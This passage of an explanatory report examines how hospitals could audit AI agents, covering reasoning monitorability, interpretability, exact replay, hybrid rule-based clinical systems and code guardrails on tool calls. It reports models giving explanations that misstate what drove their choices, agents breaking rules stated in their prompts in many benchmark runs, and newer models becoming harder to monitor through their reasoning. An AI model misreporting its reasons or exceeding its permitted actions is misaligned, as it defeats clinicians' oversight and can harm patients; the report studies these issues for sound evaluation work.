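the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% scores 0.2.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other, sometimes stronger, models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information other models lack. But 5% to 15% of the explanations left every predictor with the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 explained that a car should not swerve to save four men if that would kill four women, because it should avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve. A reviewer who has only one explanation cannot tell whether it is misleading.

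Most of these tests predate the strongest current models, whose reasoning may be less informative. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, meaning that people can learn less about the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative.

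Written reasoning therefore gives a reviewer a hypothesis about which input produced the decision. It is more useful for explaining why a rule is right. Unlike MYCIN, a language model can explain that young children shouldn't be given tetracycline because it stains their developing teeth. A pharmacist can check that reason in a textbook, whether or not it influenced the model's order.

### Citations to source documents

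Citations can help a reviewer determine whether the input data are correct and whether the dose is medically justified, two questions that a rule engine's design does not automatically answer. If the agent links "clearance 35" to a laboratory report, the reviewer can check the patient's name, the date and the figure. If it links the dose to a guideline, the reviewer can read the medical reason and judge whether it applies to this patient.

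The link between a statement and its cited source may be faulty. The checking instructions in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) distinguish between invented sources, real sources that the model misrepresents, and real sources with the wrong identifier. Software can detect many invented sources and wrong identifiers by searching a database. Misrepresentation, such as citing a trial as showing a large benefit when it found none, is harder to catch because somebody has to read the source. *MedCite* (2025) notes that even experts may disagree about whether a document partly supports a medical statement.

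A correct citation does not prove that the document influenced the decision. The model may have chosen the dose from what it learned in training and then found a guideline that supports it. This hardly matters to a reviewer checking whether the dose is right, but it matters more when the hospital updates the guideline and expects the agent's orders to change.

### Reading the network's internal activity

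Interpretability researchers look for causes in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks these numbers into a small set of active features, each described in words. Newer tools answer questions about the activations or describe them in prose. In earlier tests, such tools helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

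They have been less useful for behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd responses, edit the prompts, and sample 30 responses to each version. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was shown a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

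The researchers then asked a second model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three developers. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The tool that writes prose descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases where an edit had changed the behaviour.

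The study excluded the more direct causal tests, which alter activations, and its main target models were fairly small. There is even less evidence in medicine, where *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no work that tests causes inside the network. A hospital that rents a closed model could not use these tools anyway, because it has no access to the activations.

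But the prompt edits did identify causes, and a hospital can make such edits without seeing inside the model. It could change only the kidney clearance, from 35 to 60, and run each version 30 times, since a single rerun may differ for unrelated reasons. If the interval between doses changed from 48 to 24 hours in nearly every run, the clearance would clearly be affecting the dose. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at roughly one to two dollars.

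Testing edits is probably the best way to find which input produced a neural agent's decision. However, it does not reveal a rule, and somebody has to guess which edits to try.

### Making the model repeat itself exactly

Repeated runs are necessary because a model's answer can vary with the random choice of tokens and with rounding in the chip's arithmetic. Developers can fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls the choice of tokens but not the arithmetic. Outputs can therefore differ even with the same seed and settings, according to *CoRun*.

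Making the arithmetic independent of the batch removes that variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical output in 1,000 repeated runs of an open model. Two programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now include the method, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026). But the output may also change if the server divides a long prompt differently between runs, or reuses stored results in one run and recomputes them in another. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that a guarantee of identical output has to cover the whole server.

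In a test in *LLM-42*, adding one request that needed reproducible output reduced the speed of the entire batch by 56%. The paper's alternative is to generate text quickly, check it with fixed arithmetic, and go back wherever the two differ. Most of the slowdown then affects only the requests that need exact reproducibility.

With such a system, a hospital can replay a neural agent's decisions as well as a rule engine's, provided it keeps the model, the software and every input. But replay does not explain why the agent made a decision. If the model chose amoxicillin, rerunning it repeats the same billions of calculations and produces amoxicillin again. The reviewer learns that server load did not cause the choice, but not what did. Replaying a rule check, by contrast, leads to a rule that a pharmacist can read.

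Exact replay makes experiments cleaner. If a reviewer changes one input and the order changes, the edit must have caused the difference. But the input may not have mattered medically, since deleting a comma could change the choice when two drugs are almost equally probable.

### Whether medicine needs the reasons

The philosopher Alex London argues that in medicine, tested reliability matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Doctors' judgements are often opaque too. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to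 explain may harm patients needlessly. The hospital should instead test each system on the exact task it will perform, compare it with current care, and keep checking it in use.

London applies this to a well-known case in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network's prediction was accurate, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Using the network to decide who needs intensive care would be a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that task. This is a good argument for careful testing, but someone first has to notice the mismatch between what the network predicts and how it would be used, and a readable model makes that easier.

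Average accuracy is also little help to someone reviewing a single case. If an agent places 500 orders a week for a hospital and gets 98% of them right, about ten will be wrong each week, but the average does not show which ones. A pharmacist checking one order needs evidence about that patient. The need is greater when nobody checks an order before it takes effect. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds the case against autonomous black-box systems compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

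A reviewer can trace some errors without knowing the model's internal reasons, just as a doctor can investigate a lithium overdose from the prescribed dose, the blood level and the times of both, without knowing how lithium works. From a good log, the reviewer could discover that a neural agent had used another patient's kidney result. But if the allergy entry and the kidney result were both correct and the model ordered the full dose anyway, the reviewer could not tell why from the log. With a rule engine, the reviewer could look for a missing or faulty rule and correct it. With only a language model, the hospital would have to change the prompt or the model and then test whether the error still occurred.

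## Tests of hybrid systems on clinical tasks

A faulty rule is easier to correct than a faulty model only if the system leaves a trace that people can follow to the rule. Researchers have tested many hybrid systems on clinical tasks, but most of these tests measure how often the answers are right and provide little information about the traces.

The broadest review of clinical tests of hybrid systems is by Gorenshtein and colleagues (2026), who found 3,166 records and kept 21 studies. The studies cover 18 clinical settings and range in size from 20 cases to 197,761 clinical notes. Only nine tested the system on independent data, and 12 reported an explicit mechanism for auditing the system.

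Fourteen studies compared a hybrid with a baseline. The median improvement was 9% for structured output, 16% for rules in the prompt, 26% for knowledge retrieval and 40% for iterative validation, in which the symbolic component can reject a draft. The review concludes that performance improves when the symbolic component has more authority.

### What the median gains conceal

Gorenshtein and colleagues did not pool the results in a meta-analysis because the studies differ in their tasks, metrics and baselines. These differences are also a problem for the medians. The 40% figure appears to come from the four studies below, whose results have the same median and range that the review gives for iterative validation. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds.

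| Task | Metric | Baseline | Hybrid | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Accuracy | 70.2% (a larger medical language model) | 73.9% | 5% |
| Sleep apnoea risk | Accuracy | 82.6% (GPT-3.5) | 99.5% | 20% |
| Prostate scan reports | F1, study inclusion | 0.63 (GPT-4) | 1.00 | 59% |
| Terms in cancer notes | Accuracy | 55.0% (a rule-based tool) | 88.3% | 61% |

The median depends heavily on the choice of metric. The scan-report study also measured how well the system recognised recurrent cancer, where F1 rose from 0.95 to 1.00, a gain of 5%. If the table used that result instead, the median would be 13%.

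*NSSC* (García-Barragán, Sakor and colleagues, 2024), in the last row, is a more unusual case. It links terms in Spanish breast cancer notes to codes in a medical vocabulary. Its baseline, BioFalcon, is a rule-based tool, so the 61% measures what a symbolic system gains from neural components. The symbolic part of NSSC also cannot reject an answer. It proposes candidate codes, and a language model picks among them when the match is unclear, which is closer to retrieval than to iterative validation. Without this study, the median for iterative validation drops to 20%, below the figure for retrieval.

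The review is also inconsistent about the quality of its evidence. It rates all 21 studies at high risk of bias in the text, but rates 15 of them at low risk in a table. The high ratings are attributed mainly to weak analysis, such as not checking whether a system's stated probabilities match its error rates. Under the review's own methods, however, this omission alone should not normally count against a study. The table follows those methods more closely, though not always convincingly. For example, the review gives the scan-report study a low rating on the grounds that deterministic logic reduces "stochastic bias risks", but this describes the system rather than the design of the test.

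### GPT-4 and an expert system on scan reports

*Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* (2025) used 206 consecutive reports of PET/CT scans for prostate cancer. GPT-4 extracted 26 items from each report, or 5,356 in all. An expert system then checked these items against medical rules and produced the final labels.

The researchers wanted to know whether each patient qualified for a research study, whether the cancer had returned, and what level the report gave for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for the disease. They compared the answers with physician-derived references, and an adjudicator who did not know the source of each answer reviewed the disagreements.

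| | Study inclusion (F1) | Recurrence (F1) | Correct PSA values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.63 | 0.95 | 96.6% |
| Physicians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 98.1% |
| GPT-4 with the expert system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

GPT-4 alone got the PSA value wrong in only about seven reports, so it could evidently read them. It did much worse on study inclusion, perhaps because inclusion depends on several conditions at once. A rule engine combines conditions reliably once it has the right facts, which is probably the best case for a hybrid. The perfect scores don't rule out occasional errors, since a system that made errors in 1.4% of reports would still process 206 without a mistake about one time in 20.

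Gorenshtein and colleagues also report that the system blocked 100% of attempts to reveal patients' identities. They had planted two reports that still contained identifying details, and the system caught both. This shows the check can work, but two reports are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

According to the paper, the system always produces an auditable chain of reasoning. However, the scores in the table measure the labels rather than the chain, and the chain is unsound if the facts GPT-4 extracted are wrong.

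### Prolog and the diagnosis of sleep apnoea

The highest accuracy in the review belongs to ProCDS, which Tan, Li and colleagues, in *Prolog-Driven Rule-Based Diagnostics with Large Language Models for Precise Clinical Decision Support* (2025), tested on obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. The system uses Prolog, a programming language for logical rules:

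1. A language model reads the medical guidelines and the patient's record and extracts rules and facts. A second prompt asks it to add any that are missing.
2. The model translates both into Prolog code.
3. A Prolog engine derives whether the patient is at high or low risk.
4. If the engine returns an error or no usable result, the model revises the facts and rules, and the engine runs again.

The data came from 1,797 patients at a hospital in Shanghai. The researchers drew up 14 rules, which experts validated, and classed a patient as high-risk if three or more applied. The paper's description suggests that these classes also served as the correct answers. If so, the test was largely circular, because a program that applied the rules without error would score 100% whether or not the rules identified sleep apnoea.

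Tan and colleagues also hid two pieces of information for each of 10% of the patients, chosen at random. In a third version, they hid facts that affect several rules, such as weight, for 10% of patients.

| System | Complete data | Random facts hidden | Key facts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCDS with Llama 3 | 99.5% | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| ProCDS with GPT-3.5 | 99.6% | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| BERT | 92.2% | 86.5% | 81.1% |
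| GPT-3.5 | 85.2% | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 82.6% | 82.8% | 84.1% |

The review contrasts the 99.5% in the first row with the 82.6% in the last, which is the weakest baseline on complete data. BERT, a much smaller and older neural network that the researchers trained for the task, reached 92.2%. The two figures in the review are also for different language models, Llama 3 (99.5%) and GPT-3.5 (82.6%). One of the paper's peer reviewers suggested that Tan and colleagues test Llama 3 by itself, but the published results do not include that test.

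The accuracy of ProCDS with GPT-3.5 fell by more than 14 percentage points when 10% of the patients had missing facts. This drop is hard to explain, because misjudging every one of those patients should have lowered accuracy by no more than 10 points.

The engine's veto, which sends errors back for revision, added little accuracy on complete data. ProCDS with Llama 3 was already 99.4% accurate before revision, which raised this by about 0.1 points. As with the OLDCARTS tracker, most of the gain came from another part of the system. Revision helped far more when random facts were missing, raising accuracy from 84.9% to 91.4%.

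The revision step makes the system harder to audit. The model writes the rules and may change them mid-case if the engine cannot reach a result, so similar patients could be assessed under different rules. The Prolog derivation is exact, but a hospital would have to store each patient's rules and have someone check them against the guideline.

### What a current model might score alone

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and the planning tests show how quickly such comparisons become outdated. If 14 explicit rules determine the right answer for a sleep apnoea patient, a current model with those rules in its prompt only needs to read the record, compare some numbers and count to three. It would probably score close to the hybrid, and it might do nearly as well on the inclusion criteria for the scan reports.

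The case for a hybrid would then have to rest on its traces and on the rare errors that rules can block. To measure the benefit of the rules, researchers need to run the same current model with and without them on the same cases.

In *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts*, Ekingen and Ucdal (2026) tested a system that used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It correctly answered 29 of 30 multiple-choice questions (96.7%) about acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and related conditions. Ten general surgeons averaged 82.3%, ten gastroenterologists 78.7% and ten emergency physicians 71.0%. The main results include no score for either model alone, so they cannot show whether the system's symbolic rules helped.

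Ekingen and Ucdal describe a symbolic part that encodes the Tokyo Guidelines 2018, an international standard, as a graph with production rules, not just as text in a prompt. Acute cholecystitis is "suspected" if the patient has at least one local sign of inflammation and at least one general sign, such as a fever above 38 °C, and "definite" if a scan also shows characteristic changes. Other rules grade severity. For example, a platelet count below 100,000 per microlitre makes the case severe. A module can reject answers that break the rules.

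However, this module acts when the two models disagree. If both choose the same forbidden answer, nothing in the description indicates that the rules would stop it. The module also estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network and runs it again. Outside users cannot do this to GPT-5.2 or Gemini, so it is unclear how closely the working system matches the description.

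The test also favoured the system because an expert panel set the correct answers using the same Tokyo Guidelines that the system encoded, and one panel member had checked the encoded rules. Ekingen and Ucdal accept that the score reflects consistent use of the guideline and does not imply that the system is generally better than physicians. Because the test had only 30 questions, the system's 29 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 83%.

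### Ratings of traceability

Accuracy is a poor substitute for a direct test of the trace, because a system that uses a reasoning shortcut can get every answer right while giving the wrong reasons. The review's most direct evidence is a clinician rating of 4.8 out of 5 for traceability, which seems to come from *An Explainable AI Framework for Corneal Imaging Interpretation* (Wang, 2025), a study of 20 eyes.

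Wang's system matches measurements of the cornea to a knowledge graph and estimates the probability of keratoconus, a disease that thins and distorts the cornea. DeepSeek and GPT-4 then turn the result into a report. Two specialists, who had also set the reference diagnoses, gave the reports a mean rating of 4.7 for traceability and 4.8 overall.

The raters were judging how traceable a fluent report seemed. They did not have to use it to find a planted error, or check that the written reasons matched the calculation. A similar pilot study, *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography*, reports high ratings from specialists. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the three clinicians at least did not know whether the answers they scored came from a traceable knowledge graph, a language model on its own or a model that retrieved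 guidelines.

Some traces look like proofs but are text generated by a language model. In *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a language model helps derive the diagnostic rules from medical texts and later generates the "proof tree" for each diagnosis. The tree may well be accurate, since the model's prompt contains the facts and rule applications, but someone would have to compare it with the reasoning engine's own record before relying on it.

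### A direct measurement of traces

Das, Sil and Sarkar examined the traces themselves in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (2026). Their engine explains the results of an earlier symbolic reasoner that scores how well a patient's findings match a disease (*Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping*, 2026). The evaluation involved no language model, so it shows what the symbolic half of a hybrid system can record.

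The engine turns a patient's data into named facts and applies coded rules to them. For each step, it saves the premises, the rule, the conclusion and a reason or source. It can recommend a confirmatory test only if the relevant finding is missing and a policy file lists that test for the disease.

Das and colleagues ran the engine on 11,289 patients from six public datasets and compared each patient with dengue, malaria and influenza. Each of the 33,867 resulting traces contained a list of facts and a report. All 203,202 scores in the traces matched the reasoner's original output.

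These checks confirm that the fields are not empty and the numbers agree, but not that a trace contains everything that mattered. Das and colleagues call the traces "partial execution records" because some steps keep at most eight of the relevant findings and one type of step omits the numerical condition it tested.

They also planted five kinds of fault in each of 90 traces, including a false fact about the patient, a rule that did not exist and a missing source file. A checking program caught all 450 faults and accepted the 90 unaltered traces. However, the program checked for exactly these kinds of fault, and it confirmed only that each source file existed, not whether the file supported the statement.

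A more informative experiment used the same 90 traces. The engine normally distinguishes unmeasured findings from measured findings that the knowledge graph represents only in part. When the researchers made it treat both as missing, along with measured findings that did not point to the disease, its recommendations changed in 20 traces. Ten recommendations for urgent review disappeared, and 30 others appeared: ten each for oral fluids, rest and laboratory tests.

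The researchers then replayed the rules on the stored facts and reproduced all 40 changes. In ten dengue traces, the engine had begun to treat haemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that can be a warning sign, as unmeasured. This switched off the rule for urgent review and switched on one for supportive care. A reviewer could trace each changed recommendation to a particular fact and rule, as advocates of symbolic records promise. Few of the accuracy studies offer comparable evidence.

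The record was less reliable about its own inputs. In 12,117 of about 1.7 million rows of evidence, one part of the output marked a finding as observed and another marked it as missing. All came from five recurring terminology mismatches. The engine used the first marker, so its recommendations were unaffected, but an auditor who read only the second would be misled. Das and colleagues warn that if the first marker were wrong, the engine might fail to recommend a test the patient needed. Two clinicians reviewed the recommendation policy, but the authors state that clinical correctness still needs separate evaluation.

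### A deterministic module that outsiders cannot inspect

*SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that uses a language model only to extract symptoms and, optionally, explain the result. Software matches the symptoms to an expert-written list, and a deterministic module then ranks the possible diseases.

In a test on 42 written cases in child neurology, SymptomWise ranked the correct diagnosis first in 30 cases (71%) and in the top five in 37 (88%). The correct diagnosis was defined as the consensus of four specialists. The paper reports no result for a language model alone.

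The same validated symptoms always produce the same ranking, so the reasoning step can be replayed. But the module is proprietary, and Henry and colleagues do not disclose its formula or the values that set how strongly each symptom counts for or against a disease. An outside reviewer could see that a child's seizures and weakness led to a diagnosis, but not why that diagnosis ranked above another disease with the same symptoms. For auditing, this deterministic system may be little better than a neural network with secret weights.

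The module's input also records each symptom only as present or absent, with no value for symptoms nobody asked about. A ranking of diseases does not include "healthy" unless someone adds it, and in at least one case the system labelled a normal pattern as a disease. Henry and colleagues attribute this to the system's focus on disorders.

### Failures and running costs

The most common limitation in the review, reported by eight studies, was symbolic knowledge that had fallen behind current evidence. Seven had trouble with entity linking, the step that matches words in a note to entries in the symbolic component. One liver system could not link the phrase "liver gunk" to any medical concept.

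A linking failure can be dangerous because a rule cannot act on a fact the software has missed. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient "came out in hives on Augmentin", which contains amoxicillin, a penicillin. If the software does not link this to a penicillin allergy, the allergy rule never applies. The trace would then show an order that passed every check, and a reviewer would have to read the original note to find the omission.

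In six studies, the symbolic component failed to block some false statements from the language model. One system built a knowledge graph containing the claim that exercise causes sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Once such a claim is in the graph, later answers can cite it as structured knowledge.

The review reports that iterative validation causes delays of 2 to 88 seconds per query. Its text attributes this range to the scan-report system, but its table lists the 88 seconds beside the eye study, and Wang reports about 95 seconds. A minute's delay is tolerable for a routine antibiotic order but could matter in an emergency. Symbolic software can also be slow. The engine built by Das and colleagues, which uses no language model, averaged between 15 and 85 seconds per patient, depending on the dataset. Slow reading of large spreadsheets may account for part of that time.

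The review also reports a hundredfold increase in cost, citing NSSC. The figure apparently comes from a table in which García-Barragán and colleagues compare versions of their own hybrid on 438 terms:

| Language model and prompt | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 44.2% | $0.12 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 75.1% | $0.49 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 85.1% | $8.80 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 88.3% | $11.46 |

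The version in the last row cost about 95 times as much as the one in the first, at 2024 rates, because it used a better language model and a longer prompt. Every version included the symbolic component, so this difference is not evidence that adding rules multiplies costs by a hundred. Even the most expensive version cost under three cents per term.

Rules can also save money. In a study by Liu, McCoy, Chen and Wright, included in the review, 99 rules filtered clinical notes about statins before GPT-4o read them. This cut model calls by 70% without losing any relevant notes.

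### The cost of writing the rules

People's time may cost more than computing. Gorenshtein and colleagues report that experts took 18 months to write the cancer-staging rules in the scan-report system. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) explain that the work is slow because clinicians have to help extract the rules, evaluate them and validate them in practice. This usually takes several rounds with developers, and clinicians' patients come first.

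Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, use a language model to translate diagnostic manuals into a draft logic program, which a separate engine then runs. Experts can review such a program before it affects a patient, which is much safer than letting a model revise the rules during a case, as ProCDS does.

Sivasothy and colleagues tested how well language models draft clinical rules. They started with an existing set of rules for monitoring COVID-19 patients, written by clinicians with more than 80 years of combined experience and used in two hospitals. These rules sorted patients' reports of their symptoms and vital signs into red, amber, green or uncertain. The researchers asked eight language models to write equivalent rules, then ran the clinicians' and the models' rules on 3,277 assessments from 109 patients.

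When the prompt did not list the variables to use, the models tended to write rules for detecting COVID-19 rather than for judging how ill a patient was. When the prompt listed them, rules from the ordinary models agreed with the clinicians' rules in 32% to 71% of assessments on average. For the reasoning models, which included Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, agreement ranged from 32% to 82%. Their drafts contained between 3 and 94 rules, while the clinicians' set had 41.

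Newer models would probably write better drafts. The study also measured agreement with existing rules rather than patient outcomes, so some disagreements might have been improvements. But even in the best result, the drafted and existing rules disagreed on about 600 assessments, and only a clinician could decide which was right. Clinicians must repeat this review whenever a guideline changes.

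## Tests of hard rules on agents that use tools

A symbolic guardrail needs only a few strict prohibitions, which are easier to keep up to date than a full set of diagnostic rules. Researchers have tested these guardrails mainly on agents that serve customers or work with medical records.

### How code checks an order

A guardrail works much like the loop that checks draft orders, but it checks tool calls. When the model proposes a call, software intercepts it and searches the hospital's records for the facts needed to apply the rules. It then runs the call, or refuses it and returns the reason to the model.

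For the antibiotic order, the check could look like this:

```
def check_order(order, chart):
    family    = drug_family(order.drug)
    allergies = chart.allergies(order.patient)
    clearance = chart.latest_clearance(order.patient)

    if family is None or allergies is None:
        return refuse("A0", "drug family or allergy status unknown")
    if family in allergies:
        return refuse("A1", "patient is allergic to this drug family")
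    if clearance is None or clearance.age_hours > 48:
        return refuse("K0", "no kidney result from the last 48 hours")
    if (order.drug == "levofloxacin" and clearance.value < 50
            and order.interval_hours < 48):
        return refuse("K1", "clearance below 50: leave 48 h between doses")
    return allow()
```

`None` means that the records have no entry, while a patient with no known allergies has an empty list. If the model orders levofloxacin every 24 hours for a patient with a clearance of 35, the order passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. The software then writes a log entry:

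```
time      09:00:18
call      order levofloxacin 750 mg every 24 h, patient 4471
verdict   refused
rule      K1, version 12
facts     clearance 35 mL/min, taken 07:10 today
returned  "clearance below 50: leave 48 h between doses"
```

When the model tries again with 48 hours between doses, the order passes, and the new entry lists all four rules and the facts they used.

Rules A0 and K0 make the check fail closed, which means that a missing fact leads to a refusal. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, apply the same principle to rules written for the proof checker Lean. Their program decides by the formula

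allow ⇔ (*p*₁ ∨ … ∨ *p*ₖ) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ … ∧ *r*ₘ) ∧ (¬*f*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*f*ₙ) ∧ no errors.

At least one permit must apply, every requirement must hold, and no prohibition may apply. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's verdicts always match the logical meaning of its rules.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a proof assumes: every relevant action passes through the check before it takes effect, the facts are accurate, and the rules express what their writers intended. The facts should therefore come from the hospital's database, because if the model could supply the allergy status itself, it could pass rule A1 with a false statement.

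### What benchmarks require of agents

The broadest study of guardrails is *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. They began by reviewing 80 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, for agent security and safety. In 49 of them (61%), the agent received no safety rules. Another 19 (24%) set only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". Together, these 85% had no verifiable requirements. Seven benchmarks had verifiable rules, and five were unclear.

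Unstated rules can also be inconsistent. CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for sales software, includes two almost identical questions about whether a potential customer is worth pursuing. The agent should refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other. Even with a perfect trace of both answers, an auditor could still lack a standard for judging them.

The researchers then examined three benchmarks in detail, sorting each requirement by whether code could enforce it:

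| Benchmark | Agent's work | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple methods, such as comparing a request with the database or asking the user to confirm it on a fixed screen, were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). The other five, all medical, needed software that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information.

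The medical figure is the lowest and the least certain. MedAgentBench had no safety rules, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 50. They drew 38 more from an automated hazard analysis, then set aside 31 of the 88 as out of scope. No medical expert took part, so a real hospital's rules could be easier or harder to encode.

### Violations with and without guardrails

Finally, the Carnegie Mellon researchers ran agents with and without guardrails. In both conditions the prompt contained the full set of rules.

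| Test | Model | Runs that broke a rule, no guardrail | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Tasks completed, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, 50 airline tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, 50 airline tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, 50 tasks with manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

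With guardrails, the violation rate was 0% in every test. This was inevitable because the same checks both defined and blocked violations. The more informative results are that agents often broke rules stated in their prompts, and that blocking those actions did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Of the gains on the three benchmarks, only those on τ²-Bench are small enough to be due to chance.

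The medical guardrails covered only 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. One of the others was already in the benchmark's software, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as which dosage units suit which drug. The 0% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether guardrails would catch a wrong dose of levofloxacin.

The violation rates without guardrails may be too high. Some checks needed information that the original tools did not request, such as the identity of the customer cancelling a ticket. The researchers paused the agent to ask for this information and counted the run as a violation if the agent could not supply it. This affected six of the eight medical tools.

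Tool design also affected how often violations occurred. When the medical agent had to write its own web requests, 39% of its runs had a violation, compared with 23% when it had eight purpose-built tools.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut violations on τ²-Bench from 52% to 20% of runs without any guardrail. Later results do not extend this trend cleanly, because each study encodes the rules differently:

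- *Soteria* (2026) counted 29 violations by GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, across 50 airline tasks.
- Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found that 66.3% of the calls with which a Gemma 4 model tried to change airline data broke a rule. Under a looser reading of one rule about customer confirmation, the figure was 36.8%.
- Sankar and colleagues found forbidden calls that changed data in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%) by five Qwen models, in airline, retail and telecom tasks.

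None of these studies tested a leading current model, and such models would probably break fewer rules. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health agents that talk to patients, the weakest agent had a safety failure in about one case in six, roughly a hundred times as often as the safest agents.

A guardrail can be worthwhile even for a model that rarely breaks a rule. If a model broke no rules in 300 test runs, its true rate of violations could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a hospital that places 500 orders a week might see five violations, and a guardrail would stop any that its rules cover.

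Many failures do not involve breaking a rule. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of long administrative tasks in healthcare, the best agent completed 28% of tasks. Faulty clinical reasoning accounted for 35.4% of failures and policy breaches for 13.2%.

### What a refusal costs

The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest that guardrails helped agents finish tasks because each refusal came with a reason. Sankar and colleagues tested this. Their agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guardrail, 68.9% when refusals gave no reason, and 70.9% when refusals named the broken rule and offered a hint. Only the drop from 72.7% to 68.9% was statistically significant. Agents given a reason later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% for agents given none.

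An agent can complete far fewer tasks when error messages are vague. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, built a layer that checks a medical agent's tool calls and repairs faults, such as a result that belongs to another patient. On tasks that each model could solve when the tools worked, the layer raised the rate of safe completion under faults by 14 to 47 percentage points. But in a later test, the layer replaced detailed error messages with a generic notice that verification had failed. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, then kept repeating invalid requests, and its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732.

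With the checks in place, unsafe changes to patient records by Phi-4-mini, a small model, rose from 22 to 71 in 202 runs, perhaps because more of its attempts to write to the records succeeded.

Guardrails can also block too much. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the 88 medical rules from the Carnegie Mellon study into Cedar, a language for access rules. They applied the Cedar rules to recorded runs. Among the runs that already had the Carnegie Mellon guardrails, 86 included an attempt to change a record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of them.

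The Cedar rules blocked nearly every attempt, which Mondl and colleagues present as broader coverage of the policy. But nothing in these tasks prompted the agent to break a rule, so the result suggests that an agent under the Cedar rules would get little done. The agent's actions were recorded, so it could not adapt after a refusal as a live agent might have. The study did not measure how many tasks agents could still complete.

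The benefit also depends on what the tools already check. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), guardrails raised success by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 airline tasks that triggered a check. They added little in a retail test whose tools already enforced their own conditions. A hospital whose ordering system already blocks penicillin orders for allergic patients would gain little from a second copy of the rule.

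### Rules that code could not enforce

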